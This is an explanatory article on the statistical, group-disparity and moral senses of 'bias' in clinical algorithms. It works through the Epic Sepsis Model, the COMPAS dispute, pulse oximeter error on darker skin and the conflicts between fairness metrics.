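# Technical and ethical meanings of bias in algorithms, and the gap between them in health care

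## Clinical algorithms and the several meanings of "bias"

Algorithmic bias is a broad name for systematic faults in automated systems. Some people use it when a system's predictions are consistently too high or too low, others when its errors fall more often on one group than on another, and others when its use treats someone unjustly. A system can have one of these faults without the others. The term has several meanings because statisticians, engineers and ethicists each brought their own use of "bias" to the subject, and these uses are no longer kept separate. Abeba Birhane's entry on the term in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science combines them, covering "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes".

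The differences are fairly easy to see in health care. Hospitals use algorithms to help decide which patients to watch, test or treat. Many of these are prediction models, which are formulas that a computer fits to past records to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop some condition. A model can make a mistake by missing a sick patient or by raising an alarm over a well one, and a hospital can count both kinds of mistake.

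### From patient record to decision

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Prompt fluids and antibiotics lower the risk of death, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers the Epic Sepsis Model, which is designed to give this warning. Epic released a second version in 2022 and counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

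The model uses 66 items from the patient's record, which its developers selected from 900 candidates. It combines many small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the patient. To fit the trees, the developers needed a label, the recorded outcome they train the model to predict. Under the definition in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a patient counts as having sepsis when clinicians have ordered both a body fluid culture and antibiotics, and a score of organ function has worsened by at least two points.

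Two of those three ingredients are actions taken by clinicians, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected appears in the data as a patient without sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may miss some cases. The label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. If clinicians were slower to suspect infection in one group of patients, the records would show less sepsis in that group than it actually had.

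Once switched on, the model gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but the score isn't a probability, so a score of 25 doesn't mean a 25% chance. When a score passes a threshold, an alert appears in the record and prompts the clinician to consider starting treatment. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, but each health system makes the final choice.

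The choice of threshold has large effects, and no single value suits every hospital. Wong and colleagues studied four US health systems, each of which had already tuned the model to its own past patients, and found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

A complaint of bias in a clinical model might concern any of several steps in its development and use. Clinicians' past orders shaped the label, the developers chose the inputs, and a hospital set the threshold. The clinician treating the patient then reads the alert and acts on it or doesn't. Many hospitals also let staff mute alerts for some hours.

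### What the basic measures count

Tuttle and colleagues tested the model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores. The results below are for a threshold of 25. The figures for stays without sepsis are calculated from the published percentages and may be off by a few stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
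| Not flagged | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition, here 1,049 of 31,951, or 3.3%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags, here 3,832 of 30,902, or 12.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 650 of 4,482, or 14.5%, which means about six false alerts for every true one.

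Most of the model's alerts are wrong, even though it clears seven-eighths of the patients without sepsis, because the base rate of sepsis is low. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about 29 to 1, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms. If 10% of patients had sepsis, and sensitivity and the false positive rate stayed the same, the model would flag 62 patients with sepsis and about 112 without it in every 1,000, and the positive predictive value would rise to 36%.

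For models that output a probability, calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 20% risk to each of 200 patients, about 40 of them should have the condition. If 60 do, the model has underestimated their risk.

All these figures depend on what one counts. The table treats each hospital stay as one case, as clinical studies usually do. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the model's predictions hour by hour, as a clinician on the ward would see them, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

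### Three uses of one word

Statistical bias is a systematic deviation of an estimate or measurement from the true value. A group disparity is a measured difference between groups in a system's performance, outputs or effects, whether or not the difference is wrong. Moral bias is a deviation of a system's outputs or effects from a moral standard, such as a principle of fair treatment.

The Boston results show a clear group disparity: the model missed a larger share of sepsis cases in younger patients and raised false alarms at a higher rate in older ones. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 32% of patients without sepsis. Among those under 34, it caught 35% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1%. Sepsis was also ten times as common in the older group, and the percentages alone are not enough to determine whether anyone was treated unfairly.

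Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, relate these uses by treating bias as deviation from a standard, such as a true value, equality between groups, or a principle of justice. They point out that the same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

A hypothetical clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments. The predictions are accurate in every neighbourhood, so that of patients given a 30% risk, 30% fail to come. People who live far from a bus route miss more appointments, and the model gives them higher risks. To avoid idle hours, the clinic double-books their slots, so those who do come wait longest. A statistician who checks the predictions against attendance finds no bias. An ethicist who looks at how the clinic distributes waiting finds that it falls on people who already had the hardest trip, and calls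 the system biased against them. Neither is mistaken. They disagree because they apply different standards, so more attendance data would not settle the question.

### How the uses met

The statistical term is more than a century old. MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (B)* traces "biased errors" to an 1897 article by the statistician A. L. Bowley, in which unbiased errors are those that average out to zero. It traces "biased sample" to a 1911 textbook by G. U. Yule. Neither phrase implies that anyone was wronged. Lawyers, meanwhile, used the word for judgement based on prejudice.

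The two senses of bias came together in the 1960s in research on examinations. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, researchers asked whether standardised tests discriminated unlawfully. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell's *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first quantitative definition of test bias. A test is biased against or in favour of a subgroup if a common formula, applied to everyone's scores, consistently predicts results that are too low or too high for its members. This is statistical bias, measured within a group, but Cleary added that the word may carry "a connotation of 'unfair'", particularly when the prediction is too low.

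Within a few years others objected that the fairness of a test depends on what an institution does with the scores, and proposed rival formulas. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that two of the leading formulas conflict except in special cases. Work on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. Nancy Cole, who had devised one of the formulas, later called the results disappointing because researchers had found no agreed way to determine whether a test was fair. Several participants had by then concluded that choosing between formulas meant choosing between values, which they could not do with statistics.

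In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used "bias" in another sense, for a learning system's preference for some kinds of formula over others. This is now usually called inductive bias. A system needs it to learn anything useful, because infinitely many formulas fit any set of past cases, and most of them merely memorise those cases and fail on new ones. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) remark in *Bias in Machine Learning* that the field's established meaning differs, at least on the surface, from the one in news reports about sexist or discriminatory software.

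Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), by contrast, makes moral judgement part of the definition of bias. A workshop report by Friedman, Brok and colleagues, *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), summarises Friedman and Nissenbaum's account, in which a computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A systematic error with no unfair outcome is therefore not bias, and neither is an unfair outcome that happens only once. On this definition, a sepsis model that overestimated everyone's risk by the same amount would be inaccurate but unbiased.

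Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that usually predate the system. Technical bias comes from design decisions and the limits of the tools, as when a voting machine's layout and long written instructions make it hard for people with little schooling to use. Emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users have changed. For example, educational software that rewards competition can put pupils from a more cooperative culture at a disadvantage. The classification helps trace a fault but gives no test for recognising one. In their account, discrimination is unfair when its grounds are "unreasonable or inappropriate", which no calculation can establish.

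Twenty years later, a dispute about American courts made the ambiguity much more widely known. COMPAS, a commercial score then sold by Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica in May 2016, compared the scores with two years of later arrests and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored above "low". Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been rated low-risk.

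Northpointe answered that the score was unbiased because it was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this: 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher scores were later arrested again. ProPublica replied that this was how the score looked to the judges who used it, and that it looked very different to the defendants it had wrongly marked as future criminals. In the terms of the sepsis table, Northpointe was comparing positive predictive values, while ProPublica was comparing false positive rates.

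*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the reporters' two-year dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36% to 45% and distorted the predictive values. The false positive rates barely changed, so the central finding still holds. Better data could not have reconciled the two sides. *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2017) reports that several groups of researchers studied the question after the story appeared, and all concluded that a score that is equally predictive for two groups with different arrest rates must produce unequal errors. Darlington's proof about test scores had pointed to a similar conflict 45 years earlier.

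The Boston sepsis figures show the same kind of gap. The model wrongly flagged 15% of white patients without sepsis and 6% of Black patients without it, a larger ratio than the one in Broward County. Tuttle and colleagues nonetheless describe the model's performance as similar across racial groups, and few readers would call it biased against white patients. A false alert on a ward usually means that a clinician takes another look and perhaps orders an unnecessary antibiotic, while a false high score in a courthouse can help keep someone in jail. The false positive rates don't reflect this difference in consequences or the history of how courts or hospitals have treated the groups concerned, so they can't support an ethical verdict on their own.

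## Bias as systematic error

In statistics, bias is usually a property of an estimator, which is a rule for turning data into an estimate. For example, a hospital might estimate its infection rate by dividing the number of infected patients it finds by the number it checked. Any one estimate is likely to be somewhat wrong, because a different set of patients would have given a different result. The estimator is biased if these errors don't average out to zero.

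### Bias and variance

The expected value of an estimator is the average of the estimates it would give over all the samples that chance could have produced. Its bias is the gap between that average and the truth:

bias = expected value of the estimate − true value

No single estimate can reveal this gap, because a biased rule sometimes gives exactly the right answer and an unbiased one can be far off. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter, as the average squared distance from their own expected value.

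Statisticians often combine bias and variance in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. Call the estimate T, its expected value m and the true value θ. The error then splits into two parts:

T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring both sides gives (T − m)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)². Now average over all possible samples. The first term becomes the variance, and the last is the squared bias, which is the same for every sample. The middle term disappears, because m − θ is constant and T − m averages to zero. That leaves:

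mean squared error = bias² + variance

A biased estimator can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one, if accepting some bias reduces the variance enough. Suppose a ward's true infection rate is 20%, staff observe 10 patients and, for simplicity, one patient's infection has no effect on another's. The raw rate, infected patients divided by 10, is unbiased, and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. A second estimator averages the raw rate with a fixed 15%, which might be the usual rate in the hospital's other wards. Its expected value is 17.5%, so it is biased. But averaging with a constant halves every fluctuation, which cuts the variance to a quarter.

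| | Raw rate | Average of raw rate and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Bias | 0 | −0.025 |
| Variance | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Mean squared error | 0.016 | about 0.0046 |
| Square root of that error | 12.6 points | 6.8 points |

The typical error of the biased estimate is about half that of the raw rate. The raw rate is especially inaccurate when chance produces an unusual sample. About one in nine groups of 10 patients would contain no infected patients, giving a raw rate of 0% and a biased estimate of 7.5%.

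With 10 patients, the biased estimate is more accurate than the raw rate only when the true rate is between about 4% and 42%. If the true rate is 20%, the raw rate becomes more accurate once staff have observed more than 192 patients, because the variance of both estimates falls with more data while the bias stays at −0.025.

The size of the bias also depends on the ward. If another ward had a true rate of 30%, the second estimator would give 22.5% on average, so wards with the highest infection rates would look better than they are. The estimator's mean squared error in that ward would still be about half that of the raw rate. A hospital that used the estimates to assign infection-control nurses might still reasonably worry about the underestimate, but mean squared error doesn't account for how the estimates are used.

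### The assumptions a learner needs

Averaging with 15% builds in the assumption that this ward is probably much like the others. A learning system's inductive bias consists of assumptions like this, which go beyond its data.

To make predictions for combinations missing from its data, a learning system needs a preference among the rules that fit the data. Suppose a model predicts sepsis from three yes-or-no items: fever, a fast pulse and recent surgery. Past records cover five of the eight possible combinations, and within each of those five, either all the patients had sepsis or none did. The model must still make a prediction for each of the other three. There are eight ways to fill in those three predictions, and all eight fit the records perfectly. For any one of the missing combinations, four of the eight predict sepsis and four don't. A learner with no preference among them has no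 basis for a prediction, and a million more records of the first five combinations would not help.

This problem is much larger in real models. Even if each of the Epic Sepsis Model's 66 items had only two possible values, they would allow about 74 quintillion combinations, so almost no new patient will exactly match one in the records.

Several formulas can fit the same data equally well, and developers favor some of them over others when they choose a type of model. A simple additive formula assumes that each item adds a fixed amount to the risk, whatever the other items are. A decision tree assumes that risk changes in steps at certain cut-offs. This departure from neutrality is called inductive bias, and it isn't an error, because prediction would be impossible without it.

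Inductive bias can lead to error when the assumption behind it is wrong. Either a high or an abnormally low body temperature can be a sign of sepsis, so a formula in which risk rises steadily with temperature will underestimate the risk for patients with very low temperatures, however many records the developers add. Here the inductive bias has produced a statistical bias. A more flexible formula could fit the real pattern, but it would also fit more of the chance patterns in its training records, so its predictions would have higher variance.

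### Who enters the data and what gets recorded

The ward calculation assumed that the 10 patients were a fair sample and that staff could tell who was infected. Either assumption can fail.

Sampling bias occurs when a sample differs systematically from the population that the conclusion is about. Suppose staff are twice as likely to test an infected patient as an uninfected one, because infected patients tend to look ill. If 20% of all patients are infected, a third of those tested will be. Testing more patients in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

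Measurement bias is a systematic deviation of recorded values from the true values. If the test misses a quarter of infections and gives no false positives, a representative sample will show a rate of 15% instead of the true 20%. The ward's unrepresentative sample, with the same test, would show about 25%. The two errors partly cancel, so a process with both can still produce a plausible figure.

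The sepsis label used in Boston is susceptible to measurement bias because it depends partly on clinicians suspecting an infection. Choosing the wrong quantity to measure is a separate error. For example, even a perfectly accurate record of the cost of patients' care can be a poor measure of how ill they are.

### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the fingertip, estimates the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. It is a useful case because its estimate can be compared with the true value, which a laboratory can measure directly in blood from an artery. Drawing that blood is invasive and takes longer than using the oximeter.

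The FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a briefing by the US medical device regulator for its outside advisers, explains how a pulse oximeter works. The device shines red and infrared light into the skin. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs more of the infrared and lets more red through, and haemoglobin without oxygen does the reverse. The volume of arterial blood in the finger rises and falls with each heartbeat. The device calculates the ratio of red to infrared light at two phases of the beat, divides one ratio by the other, and converts the result into a percentage.

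The ratio of ratios is meant to cancel the effect of anything that absorbs a constant amount of light, including melanin, the main pigment in skin. According to the FDA briefing, this appears not to be enough. One likely reason is that an ordinary oximeter's light covers a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. As a result, the light that reaches the blood in darker skin differs slightly from the light the conversion is based on. The remedies listed in the briefing include lasers and other light sources with a narrower band.

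Researchers find an oximeter's bias by comparing its readings with arterial blood measurements taken at the same moment and averaging the differences. If the oximeter shows 91%, 88% and 84% when the blood values are 89%, 87% and 81%, the errors are +2, +1 and +3 points, and the mean error is +2. Positive errors are more dangerous than negative ones because they hide a lack of oxygen. A patient at 88% whose oximeter shows 91% could miss treatment on a ward that gives oxygen when readings fall below 90%.

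Laboratory studies suggest that some oximeters are less accurate on dark skin than on light, especially when saturation is low. The FDA briefing cites several hospital studies since 2020 that suggest clinicians are more likely to miss low blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which points to readings that are too high. These patients also faced delays in decisions about whether they qualified for treatment.

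Pigment probably isn't the whole explanation. Members of an FDA advisory panel said in 2022 that other factors, such as weak blood flow to the finger, accounted for part of the difference. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found racial differences in performance when the pulse signal was weak. If that holds generally, a device that showed no reading until the signal was strong enough would avoid some of the error, but it would sometimes leave the clinician without a reading.

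More recent evidence comes from sleep medicine. Clinics often count an interruption in breathing only if it lowers blood oxygen by a set amount. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, checked how many interruptions visible in the airflow met this oxygen criterion. The criterion identified roughly 20% fewer of these interruptions in Black participants than in white participants.

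A constant error couldn't have caused this. An oximeter that always reads two points high will still show a four-point fall as four points. But one that reads one point high at 95% and two points high at 91% will show a fall from 96% to 93%, which is only three points. An error that grows as saturation drops would fit the laboratory findings. The researchers compared racial groups rather than measured skin tones, so other differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

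### What the FDA has proposed

The FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025), recommends testing each new device on at least 150 healthy adults while researchers lower their blood oxygen under controlled conditions. The study should produce at least 3,000 pairs of readings at saturations from 70% to 100%.

Researchers would classify each participant's forehead on the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale and ensure that at least a quarter of participants fall in each of three bands (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). They would also use instrument readings to calculate skin colour as an angle, which is lower for darker skin. The FDA warns that the Monk scale is not a proxy for race or ethnicity.

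The device should then meet three criteria, each with statistical significance:

- Its overall error, the square root of the mean squared difference between oximeter and blood values, is below 3 percentage points.
- The largest difference in mean error between any two skin-tone bands is below 3.5 points when true saturation is between 70% and 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher.
- The difference in mean error across a 100-point change in the skin-colour angle, taken where the sensor sits, stays within the same limits.

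The overall figure combines bias and variance, as the mean squared error does, and can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a device's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points. Three-quarters of the readings come from people with lighter skin and have no bias. The other quarter come from people with dark skin and are 3 points too high on average. The overall error is 2.5 points, under the limit of 3, even though the error for the dark-skinned group alone is 3.6. The comparison between bands would expose the problem at saturations above 85%. At lower saturations, where laboratory studies have found the larger differences, a gap of 3 points would be within the limit.

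The group comparisons also have a limitation, because they cannot detect a bias that is the same in every group. A device that read 2 points too high for everyone, with the same scatter, would show no difference between bands and an overall error of 2.8 points. With enough data it could meet all three criteria. Only the first criterion compares the device with the true value, so a manufacturer can satisfy the two group criteria without removing the bias.

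Manufacturers would not have to follow any of this, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations and they may take another approach that satisfies the law. The record of the previous guidance, from 2013, is not encouraging. The trade magazine Sleep Review describes a JAMA study in which Johns Hopkins researchers searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. The other manufacturers may have run the tests, since a summary can leave out data that the agency saw, but hospitals often couldn't tell from the summary whether they had.

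The draft offers a voluntary route for devices already on sale. According to the science magazine Undark (2025), a manufacturer could submit performance data, which the FDA would aim to review within 30 days, and add a statement to the label that the device has proved accurate across skin tones. The agency also proposed an online list of such devices. The draft doesn't cover many of the oximeters that shops sell for sport or general wellness, and most of these don't go through FDA review before sale.

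By October 2026 the FDA had not finalised the guidance. The device centre's list of plans, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, included the topic only under the heading "Under Construction". It has since moved up somewhat, and Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version was among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027.

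### "Risk of bias" in studies of models

Medical researchers also speak of bias in a study, including studies that test prediction models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), published in the BMJ, is a tool for assessing prediction models in health care and the studies that describe them. It defines risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in a study's estimates of how well a model predicts in its target population. If a study reports a sensitivity of 80% and the true figure among the intended patients is 65%, the study has overestimated the model's performance. Studies can also underestimate it.

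The tool uses the word "risk" because assessors don't normally know the true performance. They look instead for methods that tend to distort the result. For the evaluation of a model, the tool has 18 questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Assessors use the answers to rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear, and a single bad answer doesn't determine the rating.

One question is whether the researchers avoided data leakage, in which information from the records used to build a model gets into the records used to test it. Leakage makes the model look more accurate than it is, because some of the test answers were in effect available when it was built. Another question is whether the people who assessed the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. The Boston sepsis study shows why this kind of separation matters. If the clinicians had seen the model's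 scores, a high score might have prompted the orders that the label depends on, and the model would have appeared to predict cases that it had helped to create.

Moons and colleagues distinguish bias from imprecision, which results from testing a model on too few patients. This applies the distinction between bias and variance to the study. They also decline to use "bias" for faults in how developers built a model. A model still in development has no true performance from which an estimate could differ, so the tool's 16 questions about development concern "quality". A well-conducted evaluation of a badly built model will accurately show how poorly it performs.

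Reviews have repeatedly found that published performance figures for medical prediction models are at high risk of bias. This means that the figures may be wrong, often because the researchers used small samples, handled missing data poorly or failed to check whether a model had memorised its training records. Readers outside the field could easily think it means that most of these models discriminate.

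The tool's glossary defines algorithmic bias separately, as occurring when a model's predictions benefit or disadvantage certain groups "without a justified reason for such unequal impacts". This definition concerns the model's effects on people and whether those effects can be justified. Algorithmic bias and errors in a study's estimates can each occur without the other.

A hypothetical model picks out patients for a follow-up call after they leave hospital, relying heavily on the length of their clinical notes. Patients who don't speak the local language have shorter notes because interpreters are scarce, so the model misses more of those who need a call. Researchers test it on a large, representative set of patients, establish the outcome in the same way for everyone, and report a sensitivity of 85% for patients who speak the local language and 55% for the other patients. The study is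 at low risk of bias because its figures are close to the truth. If the hospital uses the model with no good reason for giving the other patients fewer calls, the model has algorithmic bias by the glossary's definition.

Suppose another hospital's model catches, in every group, 70% of the patients who need a call, and disadvantages nobody. Its developers test it only on the records they used to build it and report a sensitivity of 90%. The model is fair, but the study is at high risk of bias, and the model will miss more patients than the hospital expects.

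The two assessments overlap in practice. Moons and colleagues include questions of fairness in all four parts of the tool, because a study with few members of a group can give misleading figures for that group. Without accurate figures for the patients who needed interpreters, nobody would have known about the gap in the first example. But a representative sample doesn't make a model fair, and Moons and colleagues place the final assessment of algorithmic bias later, when the model is in everyday use at a hospital.

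### A target taken as given

Except for the glossary's "algorithmic bias", all the senses in this family can apply when nobody has done anything wrong. Most of them assume a target that somebody has already chosen, such as the ward's infection rate, the oxygen in arterial blood or the model's performance among its intended patients. Statisticians can then calculate how far an estimate falls from the target and in which direction, but the calculation doesn't show that the target was worth estimating. Inductive bias needs no true value, because it is a departure from neutrality.

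An oximeter that reads three points high on dark skin is biased in this sense even if no one could have prevented the error. The conclusion that its maker or a hospital wronged a patient requires further premises, for instance that they knew of the error and could have corrected it, or that they would not have tolerated it in other patients.

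## Bias as a difference between groups

Statisticians judge whether an oximeter is biased by comparing its readings with the oxygen in the blood, but many engineers use "bias" to mean a difference between groups of people. They run a model on patients from each group, calculate the same statistic for each, and call the model biased if the results differ by more than chance would explain. A fairness metric is a formula for making this comparison.

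Researchers have proposed many such formulas, and the choice between them matters because a model can satisfy one exactly and fail another badly. When a condition is more common in one group than in another, almost any model will fail at least one.

### The main metrics

In the formulas below, Y is 1 for a person who has the condition and 0 for anyone else. R is the model's risk score, and Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the person, usually because R has passed a threshold. A is the person's group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the sensitivity for group a, the share flagged among its members who have the condition.

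Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a model to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity requires that benefits reach groups in proportion to their size. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it appropriate for jobs or university places, where the law may require proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime. It is also poorly suited to diagnosis, because it does not take into account who is ill.

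Equal sensitivity requires the model to catch the same share of cases in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Here the thought is that people with the same need should have the same chance of getting help. Equalized odds adds a matching requirement for people without the condition, so that the false positive rates are equal as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

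Healthy people in one group who receive higher scores than healthy people in another "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores", as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) write in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

A clinician looking at an alert doesn't yet know who is ill, and may care more about how far to trust it. Equal predictive value requires alerts to be right equally often in each group:

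P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Calibration within groups applies a similar idea to the whole range of scores. For every score r and every group a:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

The intuition behind calibration is that a given score should indicate the same risk in every group. Without calibration, a 20% score might go with a 15% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another, and a doctor who knew this would have a reason to treat the groups differently. Calibration doesn't guarantee equal predictive value across groups, because most flagged patients in one group may score just above the threshold while those in another score far above it.

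Anyone with a table of predictions and outcomes can calculate the metrics above. Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to one person in other circumstances. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, define it as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when one changes the person's group in the true causal model, an account of which factors influence which. For a member of group a with recorded details x:

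P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ(b) is the prediction this person would have received as a member of group b, with all the effects of membership changed too. The intuition is that group membership shouldn't change how a system treats someone. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan's *Fairness and Machine Fairness* pairs the metric with a demanding principle of equal opportunity, which also requires everyone to have had enough opportunity to develop the qualifications that selectors reward.

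However, the records don't reveal the causal model. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, shows that two causal accounts can generate identical data but lead to different verdicts on fairness. Suppose a model gives lower priority to patients with few past visits, and one group has fewer visits. At one hospital, the cause is that receptionists turned members of the group away. At another, many members live far from the clinic, and their neighbours outside the group visit just as rarely. If nobody recorded addresses or refusals, the two hospitals could have the same data. The model would fail counterfactual fairness at the first hospital and could pass at the second.

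The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a dispute over whether anyone can separate a person's race from the traits that go with it, since on some accounts race partly consists of how society treats people.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, so it satisfies equalized odds. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 20% and 10%.

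| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| All flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Positive predictive value | 66.7% | 47.1% |

An alert is right two times out of three in Group 1 and less than half the time in Group 2. The model flags 24% of Group 1 and 17% of Group 2, so it also fails demographic parity.

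A short derivation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, s its sensitivity, FPR its false positive rate and PPV its positive predictive value. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags s × p × N of them and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, because PPV is the share of flags that are correct. So:

[FPR × (1 − p)] / (s × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

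Solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × s

For Group 1 this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%.

Chouldechova used this identity to show that if two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, their false positive rates and sensitivities can't both be equal. Suppose alerts in Group 2 must be as reliable as those in Group 1. If Group 2's sensitivity stays at 80%, its false positive rate must fall to 4.4%, less than half of Group 1's 10%. If Group 2's false positive rate stays at 10%, the model will raise 90 false alerts and would need 180 correct ones to be as reliable, which is impossible because only 100 people in Group 2 have the condition.

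For a model that catches at least some cases, there are two exceptions. The first is when the groups have equal base rates. The second is when the model never flags a healthy person, so every alert is correct and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the model misses some cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about risk scores that doesn't depend on a threshold. They considered three requirements: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who have the condition, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

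The proof is also fairly short. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the condition and x the average score of people without it. Then:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 20% and 10%, x must equal both 0.25 × (1 − y) and about 0.11 × (1 − y). That is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

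Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risks, including human judgement. Even when the base rates are equal, a useful score may not meet all three conditions. Giving every patient the base rate as their score would meet them, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about individual patients.

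Calibrated scores can coexist with equal error rates, although people often summarise these results by saying they can't. Suppose the model in the table reports a risk of 66.7% for flagged people in Group 1 and 5.3% for the rest, and 47.1% and 2.4% in Group 2. These scores are calibrated in both groups, and a single threshold of 30% gives both the same sensitivity and false positive rate. The groups still differ in their average scores, because people with the condition receive 54% on average in Group 1 and 38% in Group 2. This difference matters if clinicians act on the score itself, and much less if they see only the alert.

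Weakening calibration doesn't remove the conflict either. The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed "base rate tracking", which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this requirement is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases. Suppose that in both groups the average score is x for people without the outcome and y for people with it. The gap between the groups' average scores is then (y − x) times the gap between their base rates. If the base rates differ, the two gaps are equal only when y − x is 1, which requires perfect prediction.

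None of this proves that fairness is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Green and Hu's objection that drawing this conclusion is "mistaking the map for the territory". A model can fail some of the metrics and still be fair if those metrics aren't requirements of fairness.

### Unequal errors from accurate risks

Error rates can also differ when base rates are equal. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a condition at two clinics, North and South, with 1,000 patients each. Every estimate is accurate, and the model flags anyone whose risk is above 30%.

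| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk patients | 800 at 5% | 600 at 10% |
| Higher-risk patients | 200 at 80% | 400 at 35% |
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 32.5% |

The same rule applies to everyone, yet a healthy patient at South is more than six times as likely to be flagged. Flagging someone with an 80% risk is a mistake one time in five, while flagging someone with a 35% risk is a mistake about two times in three. South has more patients near the threshold, so the model makes more mistakes there.

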